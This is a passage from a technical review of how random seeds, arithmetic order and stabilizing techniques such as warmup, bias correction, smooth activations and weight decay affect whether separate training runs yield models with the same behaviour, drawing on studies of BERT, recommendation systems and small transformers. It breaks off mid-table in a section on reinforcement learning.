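Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied political opinions. They took survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States give different answers, and trained models on mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers. They measured the result with an agreement score:

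$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}$$

where n_D and n_R are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the typical Democratic and the typical Republican answer. A score of 0.5 means that it sided with each party equally often.

The models generally exaggerated the majority view. If 70 percent of the training answers were Democratic, the model would typically give the Democratic answer more than 70 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three seeds for three base models and five sequences of post-training methods, and the same pattern appeared with every seed. The typical spread between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the base model and the methods. At the upper end, two models trained on the same balanced mixture could easily score 0.45 and 0.55, leaning slightly towards different parties.

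All the versions of a model started from the same pretrained weights, so these seeds affected only post-training. If opinions behave like jailbreak failures, new pretraining runs would produce larger differences, but the experiment did not test this.

It is also doubtful whether the models had learned political opinions at all. Reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the effect of the training mixture. The models had apparently learned, in part, to choose the option numbers that happened to go with one party's answers in the training data. Models trained with different seeds can therefore agree closely on a test of values because they have all learned the same shortcut.

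<!-- Note to the editor: the Betley et al. (December 2025) seed result is left out. The research tool refused that paper's full text as "not to be used", and the supplied post reprints its abstract and introduction. Later sections should not assume it has been told here. -->

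## Why do two runs of the same recipe drift apart?

Two runs of the same recipe can differ in their initial weights, the order of their data, and how their chips carry out arithmetic. Any of these differences can grow during training until the runs produce different models.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10 for each source of nondeterminism, varying only that source.

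| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Images on which two models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Chip arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources, including random changes to the images | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One initial weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing the last binary digit of one initial weight had almost as much effect as replacing every initial weight. In one pair of runs that differed only by such a change, accuracy was 0.18 points apart after the first pass through the data, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. Both runs still finished at about 90 percent. Training seems to amplify any disturbance to roughly the same final size, so removing one source of randomness has little effect while another remains.

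The spread in accuracy is about what independent errors would produce, so by Jordan's reasoning these models were probably about equally good. They differed in which images they got wrong.

Summers and Dinneen found the same pattern in a small language model, but not in a network with no hidden layers, where changing a weight never made more than a vanishingly small difference. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

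### Arithmetic that depends on order

Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. As *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) puts it, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). In the bfloat16 number format, for example, numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

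A graphics chip splits a long sum among many processors and may add their partial results in whatever order they finish. *DASH* (2026) traces run-to-run variation in attention layers to this changing order in the step that computes gradients. Developers can force a fixed order, but doing so slows training. Summers and Dinneen measured a slowdown of about 15 percent with the software library they used.

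Many developers apparently accept this tradeoff. According to *DASH*, companies increasingly treat exactly repeatable training as standard practice, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. But *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit step by step, points out that a run can repeat exactly on its own chip and still produce different results from an identical run on a different model of chip.

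Chang and colleagues measured how quickly rounding alone separates language models. They started three runs of a model with 1 billion weights from the same initial weights and seed, without fixing the order of addition. After one step, nearly every weight matrix differed between runs by a few parts in a million. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2 percent of the weights' overall size. The printed loss, which had four digits, did not differ between runs until somewhere between steps 7 and 26.

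### Disturbing one copy of a network

Ordinary runs receive new random disturbances at every step, which makes it hard to tell when the important ones happen. Kwok and colleagues isolated a single disturbance with a method they call spawn-and-perturb. They made two copies of a partly trained network, slightly changed one, and trained both identically to the end. The change was either random noise or a shift in the direction of one extra gradient step. They used deterministic arithmetic, and without the change the two copies came out identical, so any difference at the end must come from the change.

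Their main measure was the loss barrier:

$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ L(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta') \Big]$$

where θ and θ′ are the two finished networks' weights and L is the training loss. Each value of α gives a blend of the two networks, and the researchers tried 11 evenly spaced values. Suppose both networks have a loss of 0.13 and the worst blend, halfway between them, has a loss of 1.5. The barrier is then 1.37.

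In a small image classifier, changing a single weight was enough to separate the copies, even though this disturbance was well below the noise that chip arithmetic would normally add. The same changes had much less effect by step 125 of 25,000, only 0.5 percent of the way through training. After the halfway point, a disturbance had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce any barrier between the copies.

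Summers and Dinneen's results seem to contradict this. They kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, yet the models' accuracy varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start. But they let new disturbances into the runs until the end, and they compared accuracy instead of barriers. Networks in the same basin can also give different answers to individual questions. A run's basin may therefore be fixed very early, while many of its particular mistakes can still change.

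Language models may be more sensitive to small disturbances at some points in training than at others. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that sensitivity varied sevenfold while the loss fell smoothly, and that most of the amplification happened in short windows. A tiny disturbance at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on a test of everyday physical reasoning, though accuracy stayed at 56.0 percent. The same disturbance at step 4,000 changed none. The test offers two options per question, so a model at 56 percent is mostly guessing and its answers are easy to flip. In the same study, applying an extra stabilizing measure during the sensitive windows reduced the separation between runs by a further 7 percent compared with applying it at other times.

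### Which training settings made runs more alike?

Kwok and colleagues repeated their experiment with different training settings, which directly tests whether stabilizing techniques improve trajectory stability. Their standard recipe used SGD, a simpler optimizer than Adam, with warmup over the first 2 percent of training.

| Change to the standard recipe | Effect on the similarity of the two copies |
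|---|---|
| Warmup over 20 percent of training | More alike |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | More alike |
| A wider network with 8 layers instead of 20 | More alike, with the largest effect |
| Adam instead of SGD | Less alike |
| Weight decay | Less alike |

The results for batch size and weight decay are doubtful. An appendix to the same paper describes the opposite effects, with larger batches raising the barriers and weight decay slightly lowering them. Earlier work cited in the paper does agree with the table on batch size.

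Warmup probably helps because it keeps steps small during the most sensitive period. At step 125, the standard recipe had reached a quarter of its peak learning rate, while the recipe with long warmup had reached only a fortieth. This could matter because, for a single weight, each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap between two copies by 1 − ηh, the same factor that decides whether gradient descent diverges. Here η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves downwards, h is negative and the gap grows. With h = −10, a learning rate of 0.05 multiplies the gap by 1.5 at each step, or about 58 times over ten steps. A learning rate of 0.005 multiplies it by 1.05 at each step, or about 1.6 times over ten steps. This can only be part of the explanation, because Kwok and colleagues found that the gap between real networks did not keep growing exponentially.

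Combining the wide network with the long warmup worked better than either alone, but a disturbance at the very start still produced a barrier.

These results give the hypothesis mixed support. Longer warmup made training less sensitive to the learning rate in Wortsman and colleagues' language models, and in this test it also made the copies more alike. But Adam, long the standard optimizer for language models, made them less alike. A developer could therefore improve optimization stability while making trajectory stability worse, and would not see this in the final scores, since every recipe in the test reached 88 to 90 percent accuracy. The test covered only small image classifiers and did not measure how the copies behaved on unfamiliar images.

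### Does more pretraining make fine-tuning steadier?

Pretrained networks tolerate much larger disturbances than networks with random weights. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a well-trained image classifier on a similar set of photographs, small disturbances produced almost no barrier between runs.

The forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* suggests that when pretraining is long enough, one set of features is clearly the most useful for the new task, so every fine-tuning run adopts it. Pretraining for large language models stops well short of that point, so the post concludes that fine-tuning them is probably path-dependent. It relies partly on a comparison between BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, and describes the fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa as linearly connected.

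Kwok and colleagues found the opposite for some language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo, a language model with 1 billion weights, on mathematics problems was also less stable after longer pretraining. They suggest that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this explanation.

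### From weights to behaviour

A loss barrier depends on the networks' weights, so two networks can behave identically and still have a high barrier between them. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can simply return its input. One neuron responds to positive inputs and adds its signal to the output, while the other responds to negative inputs and subtracts its signal. Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, gives a network that also returns its input, but every weight has changed sign. Halfway between the two networks, all the weights are zero, so the output is always zero and the loss is high.

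Kwok and colleagues checked for this by searching for a reordering of neurons that would lower the barriers between their two networks, but the reorderings they found did not. Networks with higher barriers between them also differed more in their internal signals. The networks had therefore probably learned different functions, although a better search might have found a reordering that worked.

The best evidence that basins can matter for behaviour comes from Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They studied McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, whose scores on HANS had varied widely. There was little or no barrier between two models that both did well on HANS, or between two that both did badly, but there was usually a clear barrier between a model that did well and one that did badly.

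The researchers then sorted the models into two groups using only the loss on ordinary questions. They compared pairs of models by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, which worked better than the ordinary barrier. The 12 models in one group averaged 9.6 percent on the HANS sentences with misleading shared words, and the rest averaged 30.1 percent. The smaller group seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger group took some account of grammar.

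Further training did not bring the groups together. In a similar experiment on recognizing duplicate questions, models near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger group, but models well inside either group settled more firmly into it. A developer might therefore be able to predict early in fine-tuning which strategy a model will end up with.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) examined where in the network the models differ by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another. This had almost no effect on accuracy on ordinary questions until more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model. Beyond that point, accuracy fell significantly if one model was from the group that did well on HANS and the other from the group that did badly. The models seem to share most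 of their processing and differ only in the last few layers.

A barrier between two models is not enough to conclude that they behave differently. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, the barriers were about as large as BERT's, but the models did not fall into clear groups. This also weakens the forum post's argument, because the fine-tuned RoBERTa models did have barriers between them. The two groups of BERT models differed slightly in ordinary accuracy too, at 84.4 and 83.9 percent, so some of the gap on HANS may reflect general quality. A barrier lies only on the straight line between two models, and the researchers easily found curved paths between good and bad models along which the ordinary loss stayed almost constant.

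Lowering the barriers between runs also had little effect on behaviour. When Juneja and colleagues trained only BERT's new output layer before training the whole network, the barriers shrank greatly, but the spread of HANS scores shifted only slightly.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

Chang and colleagues found that a shared seed makes models only slightly more alike. They tested this by repeating one of the public pretraining runs twice, from the same seed but on their own chips. The repeats started with exactly the same weights as the original and used the data in the same order. The safety training and tests were the same as in their main comparison.

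| What the two models had in common | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different seeds | 0.814 |

Reusing the seed closed only about 18 percent of the gap in agreement between separate runs and a shared run. On harmless requests, models with the same seed agreed slightly less than models with different seeds. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94 percent as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

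The change of chips does not seem to explain this. The two reruns used the same type of chip and software, yet they agreed with each other only 0.011 more than the first rerun agreed with the original. That difference is small enough to be chance.

The researchers also trained two models that each shared only half of the original's seed. One had the same initial weights but a different data order, and the other had the reverse. Among this set of models, pairs that shared neither had a correlation of 0.823, while sharing only the initial weights or only the data order gave 0.822. All these comparisons use very few pretraining runs because each run took about 745 hours of computing on H200 chips. Another seed might give somewhat different figures.

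Post-training was far more repeatable. When Chang and colleagues repeated it from the same base model with the same seed, the correlation was between 0.997 and 0.9999, although rounding still made the weights differ. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks withstand small disturbances much better than new ones. Developers can therefore expect to recreate an assistant's refusals closely if they still have the base model, at least with post-training like this, but not if they have to repeat pretraining.

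Fully deterministic training would remove the differences between same-seed runs. Engineers could then replay a loss spike exactly, and an auditor could check that a company trained a model the way it described. But an exact copy gives no new information about what else the recipe might produce. If the developer of the geography model ran one seed six times with deterministic arithmetic, all six models would treat users' wrong guesses the same way, but a seventh model trained with another seed might treat them differently.

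The same problem arises if the developer changes the recipe slightly, for instance by removing a few faulty documents or moving to newer chips. Kwok and colleagues' training was also deterministic, yet altering one weight sent it to a different basin. To find out whether a model's behaviour will survive a small change, a developer has to make such changes deliberately, retrain and compare the results.

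## Do stabilizing techniques make learned behaviour more repeatable?

Stabilizing techniques make separate runs much more alike when some would otherwise have failed. They do less for runs that already train well, where the resulting models can still answer individual questions differently or follow different rules in unfamiliar cases. The best evidence that the techniques help comes from fine-tuning BERT on small datasets, where failed runs used to be common.

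### Rescuing failed runs

BERT's original optimizer left out Adam's bias correction, which made its early steps too large. In *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (2020), Zhang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with and without the correction, using 50 seeds on each of four small datasets. One was RTE, where the model decides whether one passage implies another. Without the correction, 48 percent of the RTE runs scored below 55 percent, which is close to guessing. Restoring the correction greatly narrowed the spread of scores across the four datasets. It also narrowed the range of the training loss, so the bad runs had failed to learn even their training examples.

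Such a small change mattered because fine-tuning on a small dataset is so short. Without the correction, step t is too large by a factor of

$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

where β₁ and β₂ are Adam's two averaging constants. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so three passes through it in batches of 32 take only about 234 steps. With the usual constants of 0.9 and 0.999, the last of those steps is still 2.2 times too large. On a large dataset, the factor falls below 1.03 by step 3,000, and most of the training happens after that. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the whole of MNLI, a much larger dataset, the correction made no difference to performance.

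In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) examined failed runs, defined as those that do no better than always giving the most common answer. On RTE, the training loss of these runs stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving each of the two possible answers a probability of one half. The gradients had almost vanished in the lower layers, so only the top of the network was still learning. By the end of fine-tuning, the gradients in a successful run were nearly 100 times larger than in a failed run.

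The usual recipe already included warmup, gradient clipping and weight decay, so these were not enough to prevent the failures. Mosbach and colleagues kept them and a small learning rate, added bias correction, and trained for 20 passes instead of 3. The table shows the results for 25 seeds. Each task is scored on its own scale, where 100 is perfect.

| Task | Recipe | Standard deviation | Average score | Best score |
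|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | Usual | 25.6 | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| | New | 1.8 | 62.1 | 65.3 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | Usual | 3.9 | 84.0 | 91.2 |
| | New | 0.8 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| RTE (does one passage imply another?) | Usual | 4.5 | 50.9 | 67.5 |
| | New | 2.7 | 67.3 | 71.1 |

On CoLA and MRPC the best run hardly improved, which suggests that the new recipe mainly rescued the bad ones. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a share f of runs fail and all get the score a, while the others average b with a standard deviation of s. The variance across all runs is then

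$$\text{Var} = (1-f)\,s^2 + f(1-f)(b-a)^2$$

A failed run on CoLA scores 0. If the usual recipe's successful runs had the same average (62.1) and standard deviation (1.8) as the new recipe's, its overall average of 45.6 would mean that about 27 percent of its runs failed. The formula gives a standard deviation of about 27 points, close to the 25.6 that Mosbach and colleagues observed. Differences between successful runs account for less than 1 percent of that variance.

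The RTE figures probably understate the improvement. Always giving the most common answer scores 53 percent on RTE, and the usual recipe averaged less than that, so most of its runs had probably failed. Runs that all fail have similar scores, but Mosbach and colleagues point out that this sort of stability is of limited use.

Zhang and colleagues found two other remedies. One was to train for longer, and the other was to replace the top few layers of the pretrained model with random weights before fine-tuning, because those layers seem specialized for BERT's original task of filling in missing words. With three passes of training, replacing the layers narrowed the spread in 10 of 12 comparisons. On a sample of 1,000 MNLI examples, it reduced the standard deviation from 4.2 to 0.6 points, while longer training alone reduced it to 1.1. The remedies prevent some of the same failures, so a developer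 who has already prevented most failures with one gains less from adding another.

### Disagreement between successful runs

Preventing failures did not make the remaining models identical. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the training loss and test accuracy of 450 models fine-tuned on RTE with various seeds and settings. Longer training pushed the loss as low as 0.00001 without harming accuracy, but models with almost the same loss still had noticeably different accuracy. They concluded that instability in fine-tuning consists of trouble with optimization early in training and differences in generalization later.

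The spread of scores can also hide disagreement. In an appendix, Mosbach and colleagues distinguish two measures:

$$S_{\text{score}} = \text{Var}_A\big[\mathbb{E}_x[c_A(x)]\big], \qquad S_{\text{question}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_A[c_A(x)]\big]$$

where c_A(x) is 1 if run A answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The first measures how much the overall score changes between runs. The second measures how much the result on a typical question changes. Suppose one model gets only the first 50 of 100 questions right and another gets only the last 50. Both score 50 percent, so the first measure is zero, but the second is at its maximum of 0.25. Mosbach and colleagues used the first measure, as most work on fine-tuning stability has done.

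Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, retested several stabilizing methods by checking how often two models gave different answers. Their baseline already had warmup and bias correction. They compared it with four additions, training ten BERT-large models with each:

- Mixout randomly swaps parts of the network back to their pretrained values during training.
- Decay towards pretrained weights pulls every weight slightly back to its starting value at each step.
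- Layer-wise learning rates make lower layers change more slowly than higher ones.
- Re-initialization replaces the top five layers with random weights, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | RTE: standard deviation of score | RTE: answers that differ | MRPC: standard deviation of score | MRPC: answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.8 | 13.8% | 1.2 | 9.1% |
| Mixout | 3.2 | 15.4% | 0.7 | 8.8% |
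| Decay towards pretrained weights | 5.6 | 17.9% | 1.2 | 8.7% |
| Layer-wise learning rates | 2.8 | 13.7% | 1.3 | 8.2% |
| Re-initialization | 1.4 | 10.0% | 0.8 | 7.1% |

On MRPC, Mixout cut the standard deviation of scores by about 40 percent but barely changed how often two models disagreed, so the scores alone would have made the models seem much more alike than before. Only re-initialization improved on the baseline by every measure on every dataset, but two models trained with it still disagreed on one in ten RTE questions.

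Jordan's reasoning suggests that the baseline models may have been equally good at RTE on average. Two models disagreed on 13.8 percent of a test with about 139 questions. If their errors were independent, that alone would give a standard deviation in accuracy of about 2.2 points, and the observed standard deviation was 1.8. So there was no sign of real differences in accuracy for a stabilizing technique to remove, even though the models disagreed on individual questions.

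Du and Nguyen also found that measures of instability agreed less when the models were more stable. So the spread of scores tells a developer least about how much the models disagree when training is going well, as it usually is when choosing between two good recipes.

### Reducing prediction differences at Google

Google's engineers have a commercial reason to want repeatable models. Their recommendation systems predict how likely a user is to click on each item and use the predictions to decide what to show. If a retrained model makes different predictions, a user who repeats a search may not find a result they saw earlier. Small differences can also grow, because the items a model shows determine which clicks it later trains on.

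In some of these systems, two models trained in the same way gave very different predictions despite similar average accuracy. Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, measured this with the relative prediction difference:

$$\Delta_r = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{|a_t - b_t|}{(a_t + b_t)/2}$$

where T is the number of examples, and a_t and b_t are the two models' predicted chances of a click on example t. If one model predicts a 2 percent chance and the other 3 percent, they differ by 40 percent.

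Shamir and Lin attribute much of the problem to ReLU, a popular activation function (the step in each neuron that lets a network learn more than straight-line relationships). ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 as the input crosses zero. Suppose that, on the same training example, rounding differences leave a neuron's input at −0.001 in one run and 0.001 in another. The neuron passes back no gradient in the first run and the full gradient in the second. Other neurons then adapt to this one, and the runs move further apart.

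They replaced ReLU with a smooth version called SmeLU, which joins the two straight parts with a curve:

$$\text{SmeLU}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le -\beta \\ \dfrac{(x+\beta)^2}{4\beta} & -\beta \le x \le \beta \\ x & x \ge \beta \end{cases}$$

Here β sets the width of the curved part and is unrelated to Adam's constants. The slope within the curve is (x + β)/(2β). With β = 1, the two runs in the example would have slopes of 0.4995 and 0.5005, so they would make almost the same update. A wider curve generally makes predictions more repeatable, but if it is too wide, the network becomes nearly linear and loses accuracy.

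In one advertising system, the predictions of two ReLU networks differed by 17 percent on average. Averaging the predictions of three networks reduced this to 12 percent. A single SmeLU network reduced it to 7.5 percent and was as accurate as the three averaged together. In another system, SmeLU cut the difference from 20 to 10 percent. But the effect on what users saw could be much smaller. In a content recommendation system, the rate at which recommendations changed places fell by only 6 percent.

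*Smooth Activations and Reproducibility in Deep Networks* (Shamir, Lin and Coviello, 2020) also reports that prediction differences increased when networks with smooth activations were trained without normalization, although these networks still did better than ReLU networks. Without normalization, the inputs to neurons tend to grow during training, so the curved part of the activation function, which has a fixed width, covers less of their range. The result is one of the few direct signs that a standard stabilizing technique can make individual predictions more repeatable.

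Shamir and Lin warn that smooth activations lose their benefits if the runs start from very different weights or shuffle their data too aggressively. A smoother loss has fewer low points but still has many, and runs that start far apart may end in different ones.

An experiment from their earlier paper seems to contradict this. Shamir and colleagues trained 40 networks with each activation function on a public dataset of advertising clicks from the company Criteo, giving every network its own initial weights and data order. They measured how far each network's predictions were from the average of all 40. The relative difference was 36.3 percent with ReLU and 22.5 percent with the best SmeLU setting. SmeLU's improvement was smaller when the networks shared their initial weights or saw the data in the same order.

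Poor runs may explain the contradiction. The researchers also measured how reliably each network ranked clicked advertisements above ignored ones. The standard deviation of this score was 0.0144 with ReLU and 0.0012 with the best SmeLU setting, so some of the ReLU networks had probably trained much worse than others. Both this spread and the prediction difference fell as the researchers widened SmeLU's curve up to its best setting. Both were larger with Swish, another smooth function, than with ReLU. Much of SmeLU's benefit on this dataset may therefore have come from preventing bad runs, as with BERT. Even with SmeLU, a prediction difference of 22.5 percent remained.

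Language models already use smooth activations, and this has not been enough to make their behaviour repeatable. BERT, for example, uses GELU, a smooth activation that Shamir and colleagues tested, but McCoy and colleagues' BERT models still varied widely on the HANS test.

### Steady training with opposite results

All the tests above except HANS used data like the training data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied how models behave on unfamiliar data when every run trains smoothly. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For example, "The dog will chase the cats that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cats that can swim?"

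A model could form the training questions correctly by following either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "will" or "can") to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause to the front. Both rules worked in training because the first auxiliary always belonged to the main clause.

The researchers then tested the models on sentences like "The dog that can swim will bark". The hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the linear rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" A model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100 percent on these sentences, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0.

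With each mixture of training data, Qin and colleagues trained models from the same 50 seeds. A later study that followed the same training procedure lists gradient clipping and 10,000 steps of warmup among its settings. In Qin and colleagues' runs, the training loss was steady and similar across seeds, and every model was perfect on familiar questions. But accuracy on the new sentences was often unstable. It settled in some runs, while in others it kept swinging up and down until training ended.

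To measure the swings, the researchers tested each model every 2,000 steps and calculated its total variation:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \big|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\big|$$

where Acc_t is the accuracy on new sentences at test t and |T| is the number of tests. A run that alternates between 20 and 80 percent has a total variation of 0.6, and one that stays at the same accuracy has a total variation of zero.

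The runs that settled all ended at about 100 percent or about 0 percent. When the training data mixed sentences that favour each rule, some seeds settled on one rule and some on the other. So even a developer who tested a model on new sentences throughout training and saw it settle on the right rule could not assume that the next run would do the same.

### How the data decided whether runs agreed

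The mixture of training data strongly affected which rule the models learned. Qin and colleagues trained the models both to form questions and to copy statements, and varied the grammar of the copied statements. Some were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, as in "The dog will chase the cats that can swim". Others were centre-embedded, with a clause between the main subject and its verb, as in "The dog that can swim will bark".

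Centre-embedded sentences favour the hierarchical rule because a model has to keep track of the main subject while it reads another clause. In a right-branching sentence, the model can usually predict the verb from the words just before it. A model that learns to represent sentence structure for copying can use that representation to form questions, even though no training question requires it.

| Statements the models copied | Behaviour on new questions |
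|---|---|
| None, or only right-branching ones | None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule |
| Mostly centre-embedded, with at least 50 sentence structures | Runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule |
| A mixture of the two types | Some runs settled on each rule, and others kept swinging |
| Centre-embedded, with 5 to 20 structures | Many runs kept swinging |
| Centre-embedded, with fewer than 5 structures | Runs were steady but followed neither rule consistently |

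The last three rows show the effect of what Qin and colleagues call complexity and diversity. Complexity is the share of centre-embedded sentences, and it largely determined which rule the models learned. Diversity is the number of different sentence structures, regardless of the words used, so "The dog will bark" and "A cat can swim" count as one structure. With very few structures, the models memorized how to handle each one, so they applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With many structures, a general rule was apparently easier to learn than a long list of special cases.

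Between these extremes, the data was too varied to memorize but not varied enough to teach a general rule. Adding a little diversity could therefore make the outcome less predictable, although adding more made it predictable again. The researchers also trained models on data in which 99 percent of the copied statements were right-branching, and varied the structure of the other 1 percent. The pattern was the same, except that the models with the most diverse data settled on the linear rule. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave similar results.

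Qin and colleagues used the same optimizer and settings for each mixture, so these differences came from the data. The loss was already steady, and there were no failed runs for a stabilizing technique to fix. But they did not try removing warmup or clipping, so such techniques could still affect how many runs learn each rule. They also used small models and an artificial language with a 72-word vocabulary.

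### Weight decay and the choice of rule

*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to directly testing a stabilizing technique on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained 270 small transformers, 15 for each of 18 combinations of settings, which included the strength of weight decay. Weight decay is a stabilizing technique because it can keep output logits from drifting.

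The task was to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data:

- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". They give different results for "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. The researchers left strings like this out of training and tested the models on them. Every model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on strings like those in training.

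Weight decay made the models more consistent, according to the researchers' fuller account, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). The effect was clearest in single-layer models. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone, while the rest used the counting rule. With weight decay, all 60 used the counting rule.

Going by the first bracket would have failed on the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learn this strategy early in training and later learn to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. Weight decay probably removes what remains of the strategy, since it gradually shrinks weights that no longer help to reduce the loss. These runs had not failed without weight decay, so it helped by making one of the available solutions less likely to survive rather than by preventing failures.

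Weight decay favoured different rules depending on how many layers the model had. It increased the preference for counting in models with one or three layers, and for nesting in models with two. All 30 of the two-layer models with the strongest weight decay learned the nesting rule, but three-layer models varied widely. The number of attention heads in each layer had no significant effect.

A developer would have trouble predicting these effects. Li and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used only depth, width and weight decay to predict which networks would learn the nesting rule. When they tested it on new networks with settings that were in the data used to fit it, it ranked a network that had learned the rule above one that hadn't 95 percent of the time. For networks with settings that weren't in that data, this fell to 54 percent, barely better than chance.

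The seed still mattered when the settings were the same. Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data often changed accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by at least 10 percentage points, and in the extreme case by more than 90. The two changes had about equally large effects.

Changing the architecture did more to make the runs agree. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. Every LSTM scored above 60 percent on the unfamiliar strings, so none had learned the counting rule and all were closer to the nesting rule. LSTMs apparently have a stronger inductive bias towards nested structure, which reduced the influence of the seed.

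### Failed runs and ambiguous data

Failed runs and ambiguous training data both cause differences between seeds, but they need different fixes. A failed run has a visibly worse training loss, and engineers can often prevent it by improving the optimizer or training for longer. When the data is ambiguous, a successful run can end in any of several solutions with about the same loss, so optimizing the loss doesn't push the model from one to another. The developer then needs data that distinguishes the solutions, or a training process that makes one of them much more likely.

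Fine-tuning on MNLI shows that preventing failed training runs is not enough to make learned behaviour repeatable. Training on this dataset is already reliable, and Zhang and colleagues found that bias correction did not improve it. Yet McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, fine-tuned on the same dataset, scored almost the same on ordinary questions and very differently on HANS. The two strategies these models had learned fitted the training data almost equally well.

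Some techniques can affect both training stability and which solution a network learns. Weight decay can stop a language model from diverging, and it also removed a bad strategy from Li and colleagues' one-layer networks. Whether a technique makes one solution much easier to reach than the others may therefore matter more for repeatability than how well it smooths the loss curve.

No one appears to have published an experiment that switches a stabilizing technique on and off and compares the values or safety behaviour of language models across seeds. Chang and colleagues varied the data and the seeds but trained all models of a given size with the same optimizer settings. Fraser and colleagues repeated fine-tuning with five seeds and also kept the settings fixed.

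The BERT remedies may not carry over to safety. Longer training was part of the fix for BERT's failed runs, but when Fraser and colleagues continued fine-tuning their language models on ordinary questions and answers, the models' harmfulness stayed at its raised level or increased further.

Failed runs don't seem to explain the differences that Chang and colleagues found either, since nearly all their models had learned to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. Preventing more loss spikes and divergence would probably leave most of those differences in place, unless it also made one pattern of refusals easier to learn than the others.

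## Does stable reinforcement learning give repeatable behaviour?

In reinforcement learning on a language model, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program or another model gives each answer a reward. Repeated runs often reach similar rewards, but behaviour that the reward does not measure can still differ from run to run.

### Why early luck can last

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so a small difference between two runs changes what each learns from next. In pretraining, two runs of the same recipe train on the same text, regardless of what the model has learned so far.

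Suppose a model can solve maths problems either by reasoning in words or by writing a short program. At first it uses each method half the time, and each works 40 percent of the time. In every round the model attempts 100 problems, then trains on its correct answers until it uses the two methods in the same proportion as those answers did. Each correct answer also raises the success rate of the method used by half a percentage point, to a maximum of 100 percent.

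We would expect 20 correct answers from each method in the first round. Suppose that, by chance, words produce 24 and programs produce 16. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur in about one run in eight. The later rounds in the table assume no further luck.

| Round | Attempts using words | Correct with words | Correct with programs | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 24 | 16 | 40 |
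| 2 | 60 | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| 3 | 62 | 42 | 22 | 64 |
| 4 | 66 | 58 | 24 | 82 |
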